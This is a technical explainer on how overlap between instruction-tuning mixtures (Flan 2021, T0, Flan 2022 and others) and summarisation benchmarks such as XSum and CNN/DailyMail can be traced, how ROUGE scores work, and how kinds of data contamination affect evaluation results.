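# Overlap between instruction-tuning data and summarisation benchmarks: finding it, measuring its effect on scores and controlling for it

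## Instruction tuning, summarisation benchmarks and how summaries are scored

In automatic summarisation, a computer program shortens a text while keeping its main points. Researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of documents, each paired with a reference summary. They usually score a program's summary with ROUGE, a family of measures that give higher scores to summaries that share more words with the reference.

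XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, is one of the standard benchmarks. A high "zero-shot" ROUGE score on XSum, meaning one obtained with no worked examples in the prompt, does not show why a language model did well. The model may be able to summarise unfamiliar news. It may have trained on 200,000 other XSum articles and learned how the BBC words an opening sentence. Or it may have seen the test articles together with their summaries.

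In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) tested three instruction-tuned models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2 and Dolly-v2) and two older summarisers on XSum and three other datasets. The instruction-tuned models had the best ROUGE scores on all four, and on XSum the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 outscored the far larger GPT-3.5-Turbo. They define a zero-shot summariser as one that takes in articles and returns summaries, which the experimenter compares with the references. This definition doesn't restrict what the model was trained on beforehand, so Llama-2's lead could come from greater skill, from earlier training on the task or from chance differences in phrasing.

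### From dataset to instruction

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Instruction tuning is a further round of training on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a desired answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on over 60 datasets phrased as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task left out of the tuning. It beat the zero-shot scores of GPT-3, a larger model without such tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

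The tuning data start out as ordinary research datasets. Take an invented news item:

> Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March. Councillors voted 14 to 9 on Tuesday to shut the Mill Lane baths, the one public pool in Harwick, on 1 March. Repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million. Campaigners have collected 4,000 signatures against the decision.

A dataset built like XSum stores this item as a record with two fields, with the first sentence as the summary and the other three as the document. A template is a fixed wording with gaps for the fields. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) prompted GPT-3 with a simple template consisting of the word "Article:", the article and a request to summarise it in N sentences. A developer can use the same wording for training. If the template is filled from the Harwick record and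 N is set to one, the instruction is the three-sentence document plus the request, and the desired answer is "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March."

Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of that answer, given the instruction and the answer's earlier words. For an answer of T words, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(word T)]

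Under this formula, an equally good summary with different wording earns no direct credit. The model learns the phrasing of this dataset's references while learning to summarise.

A mixture is the set of datasets a developer combines for instruction tuning, and the rate at which training draws examples from each. The rates matter because the datasets differ greatly in size. Gigaword, a headline dataset, has about 3.8 million training pairs and SAMSum, a dataset of chats, has 14,732, so sampling in proportion to size would draw more than 250 headlines for every chat. Public mixtures such as Flan and P3 include several of the standard summarisation datasets.

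Dataset authors also divide their records into splits. Developers fit a model on the training split, use the validation split to choose settings such as when to stop training, and keep the test split for the final score. Tuning a model on XSum's training split follows this convention, but it also gives the model the kind of training that a purpose-built XSum summariser gets. A reader who sees the model's score described only as "zero-shot" may not expect this.

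Goyal and colleagues drew the distinction with named systems. BRIO is a summariser with separate versions fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The original GPT-3 had no training for any particular task. Instruction-tuned models fall between the two, but their tuning data differs. T0's data included standard summarisation datasets, while the data for OpenAI's text-davinci-001 included summarisation requests but, as far as Goyal and colleagues knew, neither CNN/DailyMail nor XSum. They did not know what its successor, text-davinci-002, had been trained on. Because its training data might have included the published test splits, they ran their human study on new articles from the spring and early summer of 2022, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC.

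### Where the reference summaries come from

Hand-written summaries are expensive, so most large datasets reuse text that a publisher had already written for another purpose. That purpose shapes the wording of the reference summaries.

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading-comprehension dataset. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, along with the bullet points that both publishers print beside their stories. They hid one name in a bullet and had a model fill it in from the article. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, put the bullets back in their original order and treated them as a multi-sentence summary. Their experiments used a version that replaces the names of people and places with codes. See, Liu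 and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used the original text, with the names left in. The versions also differ slightly in size (286,817 training pairs for Nallapati and colleagues, 287,226 for See and colleagues), so "CNN/DailyMail" in a paper does not identify one exact set of files.

For XSum, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used stories from the BBC website, each of which opens with an introductory sentence, usually written by the story's author and marked with its own HTML label. They took that sentence as the reference and removed it from the input. In one of their examples, the reference reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach, and the remaining text begins with the authorities naming the beach. People do not ordinarily want to summarise an article that lacks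 its opening sentence. When Goyal and colleagues gave complete BBC articles to the XSum version of BRIO, about 30 per cent of the outputs were very poor, including "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

Hermann and colleagues split their news articles by date, with March 2015 for validation and April 2015 for testing, so every test article is later than every training article. Narayan and colleagues split XSum, the other news dataset, at random, so its test articles come from the same years as its training articles.

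For *SAMSum Corpus*, Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) could not find a suitable collection of messenger chats, so they asked linguists to write new ones modelled on the linguists' own daily conversations. The chats contained no fragments of other corpora. Language experts then summarised each chat. The summaries had to be rather short, extract the important information, include the speakers' names and be written in the third person. A typical reference summary starts with Blair and Chuck going to meet their wedding planner after work. A model can pick up this form from a few examples.

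Gigaword, an archive of newswire stories, originally had no summaries. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, paired the first sentence of each story with its headline. They discarded pairs if the sentence and headline shared no content word, or if the headline contained a byline, a question mark or a colon. This left about 4 million pairs, with headlines averaging 8.3 words. Gigaword test sets also vary. Rush and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs at random, Nallapati and colleagues drew another 2,000, and *Concept Pointer Network for Abstractive Summarization* (2019) reports results on 1,951 pairs after those with empty titles were removed.

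Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019) built *Multi-News* from summaries on the site newser.com and the articles that each one cites. Professional editors wrote the summaries, which serve as the references. Twenty editors account for 85 per cent of the site's summaries, so a house style is likely. *Newsroom* is much more varied. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) took its summaries from the short page descriptions that 38 publishers supply to search engines and social media. They removed descriptions that largely copied the article, and they kept 8 per cent of the data as an unreleased test set.

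| Dataset | Documents | Pairs | Training / validation / test | Reference summary | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2007–2015 | 312,084 | 287,226 / 13,368 / 11,490 | The publisher's bullet points, joined in order | See and colleagues; dates from Hermann and colleagues |
| XSum | BBC articles, 2010–2017 | 226,711 | 204,045 / 11,332 / 11,334 | The article's first sentence, cut from the input | Narayan and colleagues |
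| SAMSum | Chats written by linguists | 16,369 | 14,732 / 818 / 819 | A short third-person summary by a language expert | Gliwa and colleagues |
| Gigaword | First sentences of newswire stories | About 4 million | 3.8 million / 189,000 / 1,951 | The story's headline | *Concept Pointer Network for Abstractive Summarization* |
| Multi-News | Groups of 2 to 10 news articles | 56,216 | 44,972 / 5,622 / 5,622 | An editor's summary of about 260 words | Fabbri and colleagues |
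| Newsroom | Articles from 38 publishers, 1998–2017 | 1,321,995 | 995,041 / 8% / 8%, plus 8% unreleased | The page description for search and social media | Grusky and colleagues |

The references also differ in how much of their wording comes from the article. Narayan and colleagues measured the share of words in the references that do not occur in the corresponding article. It was about 17 per cent for both CNN and the Daily Mail and 36 per cent for XSum. For pairs of adjacent words, it was about 54 per cent for CNN and the Daily Mail and 83 per cent for XSum. A summariser that copies whole sentences therefore suits CNN/DailyMail far better than XSum.

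### ROUGE, with a worked example

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004. It counts the units that a model's summary shares with the reference. In ROUGE-1 the unit is a single word, and in ROUGE-2 it is a pair of adjacent words. The count gives three quantities:

precision = shared units ÷ units in the model's summary

recall = shared units ÷ units in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

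A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as shared once. ROUGE-L replaces the number of shared units with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides this length by the word count of each text.

Early evaluations reported recall, usually after cutting every summary to a fixed length. Nallapati and colleagues explained the move to F1 by noting that length limits varied from one dataset to the next and that recall without a limit favours long summaries. F1 also includes precision, which falls when a summary is padded.

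The Harwick reference has ten words: "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March." Here are two summaries that are equally faithful to the article:

- Summary A: Harwick council will shut its only swimming pool in March.
- Summary B: Councillors in Harwick are shutting its sole public baths in March.

Nine of Summary A's ten words are in the reference; only "shut" is missing. Precision and recall are both 9/10, so ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.90. Summary B has eleven words. It shares "in", "Harwick", "its" and "March" with the reference, but its second "in" doesn't count because the reference has only one. Precision is 4/11 (0.36), recall is 4/10 (0.40) and F1 is 0.38.

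Two altered versions of Summary A show what the other scores add. The first moves "In March" to the front of the sentence, and the second replaces "shut" with "open", which makes the summary false.

| Summary | Faithful to the article? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| B | Yes | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| A with "In March" first | Yes | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
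| A with "open" for "shut" | No | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The false summary ties with Summary A on all three scores and beats Summary B by a wide margin. Papers usually multiply ROUGE by 100, which puts the two faithful summaries 52 points apart on ROUGE-1. See and colleagues presented a two-point gain on CNN/DailyMail as an advance on the state of the art. Their score is an average over 11,490 articles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of at most 0.25 points either way. Averaging over that many articles largely cancels out lucky and unlucky word choices, but it would not cancel out a consistent habit of phrasing things as the references do.

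Several references per article would reduce the problem, since Summary B might match another writer's wording. Grusky and colleagues point out that ROUGE was designed for multiple references, but all six datasets in the table supply only one per article.

A ROUGE score also means little without a baseline from the same dataset. On CNN/DailyMail, copying the first three sentences of the article scores 40.3 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 39.5 scored by See and colleagues' best model. On XSum, copying the first sentence of the truncated article scores 16.3. A score of 40 would therefore be unremarkable on CNN/DailyMail but far above the copying baseline on XSum.

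Human ratings confirm that the link between ROUGE and quality changes with the dataset. Gliwa and colleagues had two linguists rate 250 machine summaries on a scale from −1 to 1. The chat summaries had a higher average ROUGE-1 score than the news summaries (43.5 versus 39.8) but a much lower average rating (−0.50 versus 0.18).

Rush and colleagues found a similar mismatch on DUC-2004, an older test set of 500 articles with four human summaries each. Human summaries scored 29.2 on ROUGE-1 against one another, and the best version of the researchers' model scored 28.2, although they judged it far from human performance. In one Gigaword example, the White House had warned Iran of possible new sanctions, but a version of the model wrote "iran warns of possible new sanctions on nuclear work". Five of those nine words are in the nine-word headline, so the summary has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.56 even though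 it reverses who warned whom.

The same paper includes an early control for memorised references. For each Gigaword test sentence, Rush and colleagues found the most similar article in the training data and used its headline as the summary. This scored 16.9 on ROUGE-1, more than half the 30.9 scored by their basic model, which was trained to write headlines.

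## Finding out which summarisation datasets a training mixture contains

To learn whether a model trained on XSum, an evaluator often has to read several papers. The paper on the model may give only the name of a mixture, the mixture may combine older collections, and the list of datasets may sit in an appendix to yet another paper. The search has six steps:

1. **Model.** Identify the exact version, since models with nearly the same name can have different training data.
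2. **Mixture.** Find the name and version of the mixture that the developer used for instruction tuning.
3. **Component collections.** Check whether the mixture absorbed older collections, and look up each one.
4. **Datasets.** Search each collection for the benchmark by name, under every task heading.
5. **Splits.** Find out which split the developer trained on.
6. **Sampling rate.** Work out how often training drew examples from the dataset.

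T0 and Flan-T5 are useful to practise on because their developers published most of the necessary details. Both start from T5, a Google language model pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text.

### Flan 2021

The training mixture for Flan-T5 includes an earlier one, now known as Flan 2021, which Wei and colleagues built for their 137-billion-parameter model. They took 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a public library, and sorted them into twelve clusters by task. An appendix to their paper lists the datasets in each cluster.

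The summarisation cluster has eleven datasets. Six are the benchmarks described above: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, SAMSum, Gigaword, Multi-News and Newsroom. The other five are AESLC (emails and their subject lines), the English part of WikiLingua, two sets of opinion summaries from Rotten Tomatoes and iDebate, and AG News. T0's training mixture also includes AG News, but as a topic-classification dataset, with answers such as "Sports" and "Business". Searching T0's mixture under the heading "summarisation" would therefore miss it.

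According to the same appendix, Wei and colleagues tested on a dataset's test split if the library had one with answers. Otherwise they tested on the validation split and took a new validation set from the training split. All six benchmarks have test splits with reference summaries, so this rule keeps those splits out of training. A model tuned on Flan 2021 has therefore been trained on examples from the six benchmarks' training splits, but the tuning procedure gives no reason to expect that it was exposed to their test pairs.

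Wei and colleagues also counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on no dataset from the same cluster. To test translation, for example, they left every translation dataset out of the tuning data. They therefore had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested. Where two clusters were very similar, they removed both, so a model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had not trained on paraphrase detection either.

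They did not test summarisation because the average input in most summarisation datasets is longer than the 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) the model could take in. The summarisation cluster served only as training data, and under the hold-out rule every model in the main results had trained on it.

A developer who releases a single model for general use has little reason to leave a cluster out of training. If the model was trained on all twelve clusters, none of them is held out, even if the original paper reported results on unseen tasks.

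How much practice such a model had on each dataset depends partly on the sampling rate. Wei and colleagues first cut each dataset to at most 30,000 training examples. This keeps all of SAMSum but only about 15 per cent of XSum, 10 per cent of CNN/DailyMail and less than 1 per cent of Gigaword. Training then drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, except that examples beyond the first 3,000 added no weight. If dataset *i* has nᵢ examples, its share of the sampled examples is

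share of dataset i = min(nᵢ, 3,000) ÷ [min(n₁, 3,000) + … + min(n₆₂, 3,000)]

Each of the 62 datasets can supply at most 3,000 examples, so the full mixture can contain at most 186,000. The true total is lower because some datasets are much smaller than the limit. COPA, a test of causal reasoning, supplied 350 training examples, and CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, supplied 200. A dataset that reaches the limit therefore supplies at least 3,000/186,000, or 1.6 per cent, of the full mixture. The six summarisation benchmarks all reach the limit, so together they supply at least 9.7 per cent. Leaving out a cluster other than summarisation raises these shares because it shrinks the total.

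The number of XSum examples used also depends on the length of training. Wei and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens. Each example has at most 1,280 tokens, 1,024 for the input and 256 for the answer. The model was therefore trained on at least 192,000 examples, of which about 3,100 would have come from XSum. Both real numbers are probably several times higher, since many of the 62 datasets have short inputs.

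### T0

The Public Pool of Prompts (P3) had 2,073 prompt templates for 177 datasets when Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) wrote *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They trained T0 on only part of the pool, so finding a dataset in P3 does not prove that it was in T0's training data.

A table in the appendix of the T0 paper shows which datasets T0, T0+ and T0++ were each trained on. T0+ was trained on T0's mixture plus datasets that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3. T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The table marks CNN/DailyMail, Gigaword, Multi-News, SAMSum and XSum as training data for all three models. It does not list Newsroom.

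The researchers held out four tasks from T0's training: natural language inference, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to), sentence completion and word sense disambiguation. But they trained T0 on five summarisation datasets other than Newsroom, four of them made up of news, so Newsroom tests T0 on a held-out dataset but not on a held-out task.

The T0 paper is inconsistent about whether XSum was used for training. The appendix of templates labels XSum "Used in evaluation" and the other four summarisation datasets "Used in training". The XSum label is probably a mistake, because the table of datasets marks XSum for training and not for evaluation, the paper reports no summarisation results, and the model card on Hugging Face includes XSum in T0's training data. BigScience also published the training examples with the templates filled in, so anyone who needs certainty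 can search them for XSum articles.

While training T0, Webson and colleagues saved several versions of the model and kept the one that scored best on the validation splits of the training datasets. This procedure did not require the test splits. The validation splits were not training data, but they influenced the choice of model, so an evaluator who needs more test examples can't treat XSum's validation split as fresh data for T0.

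T0's sampling rule gives large datasets far more weight than Flan 2021's does. Training drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, except that a dataset with more than 500,000 examples counted as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates. Of the five summarisation datasets, only Gigaword is over the limit. It has nine templates, so it counted as having about 55,600 examples (500,000/9).

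| Dataset | Training pairs | Size counted for T0 | Size counted for Flan 2021 | T0 templates | Templates that ask for the source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,226 | 287,226 | 3,000 | 9 | 2 |
| XSum | 204,045 | 204,045 | 3,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Multi-News | 44,972 | 44,972 | 3,000 | 6 | 1 |
| SAMSum | 14,732 | 14,732 | 3,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Gigaword | 3.8 million | 55,600 | 3,000 | 9 | 2 |

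By these counts, T0 was trained on about 14 XSum examples for every SAMSum example, while a model tuned on Flan 2021 was trained on the two equally often. T0's imbalance may be larger. P3 turns each record into one example per template, and dividing by the number of templates makes most sense if the rule applies to each template's copy of the dataset separately. In that case, Gigaword's nine copies add up to 500,000 examples and XSum's ten copies to about 2 million.

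T0 also trained for much longer than Wei and colleagues' model. Webson and colleagues estimate that all their training runs together processed 250 billion tokens in about 270 hours, and that a single T0 run took 27 hours. This suggests that T0 trained on roughly 25 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Wei and colleagues used. If a dataset made up the same share of both mixtures, T0 would have trained on about a hundred times as many tokens from it.

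Both groups cut answers off after 256 tokens. Multi-News summaries average about 260 words, which is at least as many tokens, so T0 would have seen many of them without their endings. T0's training therefore resembles that of a purpose-built summariser less closely for Multi-News than for XSum.

The last column of the table counts inverted templates, which swap the input and the answer. One of T0's CNN/DailyMail templates contains the bullet points and an instruction to write a story based on them. In the Harwick example, the instruction would contain "Harwick council will close its only swimming pool in March" and the desired answer would be the three-sentence article. In Flan 2021, up to three of the ten templates for each dataset are inverted.

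Inverted examples are easy to miss in a search because the reference summary is in the instruction and the answer is an article. T0 learns to predict only the answer, so an inverted example would give it practice in writing BBC or CNN articles but no direct practice in writing their summaries. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model practised XSum's style of summary should therefore count inverted examples separately. T0 has no inverted templates for XSum, but two of its nine CNN/DailyMail templates are inverted.

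### Flan 2022 and Flan-T5

Flan-T5 is T5 after instruction tuning on a larger mixture, Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes this mixture as a combination of Flan 2021, P3, Super-Natural Instructions (about 1,600 tasks) and some datasets for reasoning, dialogue and writing programs, with 1,836 tasks in total.

The five summarisation datasets in T0's mixture are also in Flan 2021. Longpre and colleagues took from P3 only what Flan 2021 lacked, so these five should appear in their mixture once, through Flan 2021. Newsroom also comes in through Flan 2021. Super-Natural Instructions needs a separate search because its tasks have their own names and formats and may reuse the same datasets.

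The researchers chose two broad benchmarks for held-out tests: MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which an earlier Google model had done worse than people. They also tested Flan-T5 on question-answering and inference tasks that it had trained on. Neither group included summarisation, so Flan-T5's published results on unseen tasks are no evidence of how well it can summarise without having been trained to, and its XSum score is not a held-out result in any sense.

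XSum's sampling rate is harder to estimate here than in Flan 2021. Longpre and colleagues gave 46 per cent of the weight to Flan 2021 together with the new dialogue and programming tasks, 28 per cent to P3 and 25 per cent to Super-Natural Instructions. If the datasets within the first group kept their Flan 2021 proportions, XSum would supply 1.6 per cent of 46 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent of all examples. The dialogue and programming tasks would lower this figure slightly, and any XSum tasks in Super-Natural Instructions would raise it.

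Flan 2022 also mixes prompts that have only an instruction with prompts that first show two, three or five worked examples. A single training example of the second kind can contain several pairs from the same dataset, so counting training examples understates how many reference summaries the training data contains.

Developers have good reasons to reuse older collections that contain summarisation datasets. Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on equally weighted sources, then repeated the training with one source missing each time. Without Flan 2021, the average score on tasks represented in the training data fell from 64.9 to 55.3, by far the largest drop. Removing inverted templates from the final mixture lowered the zero-shot MMLU score from 50.3 to 41.7 but left the score on tasks represented in the training data unchanged at 73.8. Neither experiment measured summarisation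 performance.

The name "Flan 2022" doesn't identify one exact set of training examples. Longpre and colleagues used a slightly earlier version in their experiments than the one they released, and the released version has improved templates. Google Research published code that generates both Flan 2021 and Flan 2022, and users of the 2022 code can change the sampling rates, templates and types of prompt. When a developer reports training "on Flan", the evaluator should ask for the version and the settings, or for the generated files.

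### Later mixtures

In 2022, Iyer and colleagues at Meta tuned the OPT-IML family of models on about 2,200 tasks. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94 per cent of those tasks are also in Flan 2022 and that very few Flan 2022 tasks are missing from OPT-IML. In the OPT-IML mixture, Flan 2021 has a weight of 20 per cent and P3 a weight of 45 per cent. OPT-IML was therefore very likely trained on the standard summarisation benchmarks. This is difficult to confirm because the models are public but the mixture, with its templates and processing, is not.

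xP3 is a multilingual collection that its developers used to tune the models BLOOMZ and mT0. It has 81 million examples, and Longpre and colleagues found 53 of its 71 tasks in Flan 2022. That is enough to justify a search for each summarisation benchmark but not to assume that a particular one is present.

Derived datasets may keep a benchmark's articles but replace its reference summaries. OpenOrca, for example, pairs instructions from the Flan Collection with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If one of those instructions contains a CNN article, the model trains on the article but learns to imitate the GPT-written summary rather than CNN's bullet points. The evaluator therefore has to check the answers in a dataset derived from Flan to establish whether it contains reference summaries.

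| Mixture | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum | Gigaword | Multi-News | Newsroom | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Direct |
| T0, T0+, T0++ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Direct, with P3 templates |
| Flan 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through Flan 2021 |
| OPT-IML | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | Through Flan 2021 and P3 |
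| xP3 | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Shares most tasks with Flan 2022 |
| OpenOrca | Articles possible | Articles possible | Chats possible | Sentences possible | Articles possible | Articles possible | Flan instructions with new answers |

Flan and T0 still appear in research on how to choose a mixture. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (Chanda, Sureka and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method for dividing a training budget among 309 tasks. It uses the two collections to illustrate how duplicates build up in a pool of tasks. Three datasets are in both Flan and SuperGLUE, and T0 has several templates for the same dataset. A developer who assembles a pool from public collections can therefore pick up the same dataset more than once, though this does not show that any particular 2026 model was trained on XSum.

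Their method also shows why an old sampling rate may not apply to a new mixture. They tune a separate model on each task and measure how well it predicts the answers to every other task. They then give more weight to tasks that resemble many others, and divide weight among tasks that closely resemble each other. XSum's share of such a mixture would depend on which other summarisation tasks were in the pool, so the 1.6 per cent from Flan 2021 would no longer be a guide.

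### Closed models and the CONDA database

With a closed model, the search often ends at the second step because the developer does not name the mixture. Technical reports on such models may instead describe a search for benchmark examples in the pretraining data. According to *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such a search can reveal that a benchmark's text was in the data, but it does not provide a list of instruction-tuning datasets, so the evaluator should record training-split exposure as unknown, not absent.

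Sainz and colleagues set up a public database of such evidence for CONDA, a workshop on data contamination. Anyone can propose an entry, which others discuss before the organisers accept it. Each entry lists a training corpus or model, an evaluation dataset, and the percentage of the dataset's training, validation and test splits that the contributor found to be contaminated. It also records whether the evidence came from searching the data or from testing the model's behaviour.

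The 2024 report covers 566 entries from 23 contributors, collected up to 23 June of that year. Any percentage above zero counts as contamination. The report counts 432 entries that found contamination, of which 317 concern test splits, 95 validation splits and only 20 training splits. It counts another 144 that found none. These add up to 576 rather than 566, so the totals are approximate.

The report's summary tables, which cover validation and test splits, list XSum and Gigaword under four web-based corpora: C4, the Pile, OSCAR and RedPajama v2. SAMSum also appears under RedPajama v2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have entries for both XSum and SAMSum. The only datasets listed under Google's PaLM 2 are for summarisation, namely XSum, the multilingual XL-Sum and WikiLingua. CNN/DailyMail, Multi-News and Newsroom are not in the table of corpora, but contributors report only what they have looked for,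 so the corpora may still contain them.

To check Flan-T5 on XSum, a reader can first search the database for the dataset under both its identifiers, "xsum" and "EdinburghNLP/xsum", and then search for the model, its instruction-tuning mixture and its pretraining corpus. The search for the pretraining corpus produces a match, because T5 was pretrained on C4 and C4 has an entry for XSum. The reader can then open the entry to see which split it concerns, what percentage it gives and how the contributor obtained that figure. Sainz and colleagues warn that the methods differ so much that the entries are hard to compare.

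Searching the 2024 table for Flan gives a misleading result. The table lists 14 datasets under Flan, such as SQuAD and HellaSwag, none of them for summarisation. They match datasets that Wei and colleagues had checked for overlap with the pretraining data, but that check did not include summarisation. An evaluator who relied on the table alone would find no overlap between Flan and XSum, although XSum's training split was one of the 62 datasets in the Flan mixture.

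## Deciding which kinds of overlap undermine a result

The overlaps found by tracing Flan-T5's training data include six benchmarks' training splits and some XSum text in C4, T5's pretraining corpus. Whether these overlaps make a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to show. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that earlier access to data becomes contamination when it lets a model reach a score by some means other than the ability claimed. Flan-T5's XSum score is reasonable evidence that the model can learn to write like the BBC from examples, but poor evidence that it could summarise BBC news without them.

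### Five kinds of overlap

One item from XSum's test split can illustrate every kind of overlap. The BBC opened a match report by saying that Grimsby came from two goals down to beat Aldershot, which improved their chances of reaching the play-offs. XSum uses that opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the report as the document.

The mildest overlap is task exposure, in which the model has trained on summarisation but not on XSum. It may have learned from CNN/DailyMail that the summary of a match report should give the result, but it has not been trained to write the one-sentence introductions that XSum uses as reference summaries.

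Training-split exposure means the model has trained on other XSum articles and their summaries, as Flan-T5 has. It has seen BBC match reports with their opening sentences, though not this report. Since XSum's split is random, the training articles may include reports of Grimsby's other matches from the same season. The model could then learn names and stock phrases that recur in the test references. CNN/DailyMail is split by date, so training on its articles helps less in this way.

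Article-only exposure means the model has trained on the body of the Grimsby report without its opening sentence. This could happen if a developer added the document field of XSum's test file to the pretraining data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, call such training transductive learning. They expect it to raise scores by making the model familiar with the subject matter, but they generally don't count it as contamination.

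It can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has seen only a benchmark's articles or the articles together with their summaries. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how well several pretrained models predicted the text of XSum items. LLaMA-30B predicted these items better than it predicted the older BBC articles used as examples of memorised text. However, each item included both the article and the summary, so the result does not show whether the model had seen the two together.

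In altered-pair exposure, the model has trained on a changed version of the test pair. Palavalli and colleagues describe several changes:

- Masking removes some or all of the article, so the model may see only the summary.
- Noising changes the form of the pair, for example by paraphrasing the summary, replacing it with another model's summary or placing it before the article.
- Augmenting adds further text to the pair.

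In one example of noising, GPT-3.5 replaces the reference summary of a SAMSum chat, "Anita is at Bologna station," with one in which Anita confirms her location to Jenny and Tomy and reassures them that all is well. A search for the original sentence would miss the replacement.

XSum is especially prone to altered-pair exposure because its references come from public web pages. An ordinary copy of the Grimsby story contains the summary followed by the article, which is one of the noised forms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4 for XSum's 11,334 test summaries and found 1,756 of them (15.5 per cent), including the Grimsby sentence, word for word apart from capitals and punctuation. The search covered only the summaries, so a match may be the full story or a page that repeats just its first sentence. Either way, T5 may have trained on the reference before being tuned on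 Flan.

The most serious overlap is exact-pair exposure, in which the model has trained on the Grimsby report and its reference in the same form the evaluator will use. This can happen if a developer puts XSum's test split into a training mixture by mistake. The model may then reproduce the reference from memory. In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment as "completely invalidated" if the model has trained on the test split's answers.

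This order reflects how directly each overlap reveals the test references, but the effects on scores may follow a different order. A model trained on 200,000 XSum pairs from outside the test set could gain more than one whose training data included a few test pairs once among billions of words. In Palavalli and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, fresh examples from the same dataset often helped about as much as the test examples themselves.

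Altered pairs can also raise scores on test items that have no copy in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded duplicates of benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, despite its developers' filtering. Fine-tuning models on a realistic number of duplicates also raised accuracy on other items from the same benchmark. If the same is true of summarisation, deleting the 1,756 matched items from XSum would not be enough to produce a clean score.

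A model with web access can also find a reference during the test. If an evaluator asks it to summarise the Grimsby report, it could look up the story and copy the first sentence. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. Whether it happens depends on the individual run, so searching the training data cannot reveal it.

### Where contamination begins

Researchers agree that exact test pairs in the instruction-tuning data contaminate a score, but they disagree about lesser kinds of overlap, mainly overlap with benchmarks' training splits.

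Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leak of information that provides a signal about the correct output for at least one test example. They write the leaked training data as f(D), where D is the test set and f is an operation on the test examples, such as copying, shuffling or paraphrasing. Under this definition, tuning a model on XSum's training split is not contamination, though they accept that it may invalidate a claim of zero-shot performance.

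A training example can reveal part of a test reference by coincidence, without anyone leaking the test set. If the BBC published two stories about the same match with similar opening sentences, a random split could put one in XSum's training set and the other in its test set. The training story would then hint at the other's reference summary. An evaluator who uses the narrow definition therefore still has to look for near-duplicates across the splits.

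The narrow line is practical because developers can search for test examples and remove them. Chanda and colleagues similarly distinguish a training task's general resemblance to a benchmark from the presence of the benchmark's own questions, and they checked about 6 million training and validation examples for those questions. They also report that the developers of Tülu 3, an open instruction-tuned model, excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2 per cent of the evaluation suite. Such checks look for test examples, so they would normally leave XSum's training split in a mixture.

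Some benchmark developers define contamination much more broadly, to include training on data from the same distribution as the test set, whether or not it was intentional. They want to measure few-shot ability, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a handful of examples in the prompt. A model that has trained on thousands of examples cannot demonstrate this. They call contamination strong if the model trained extensively on such data and weak if it saw only a small fraction. By this standard, T0++ is strongly contaminated on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

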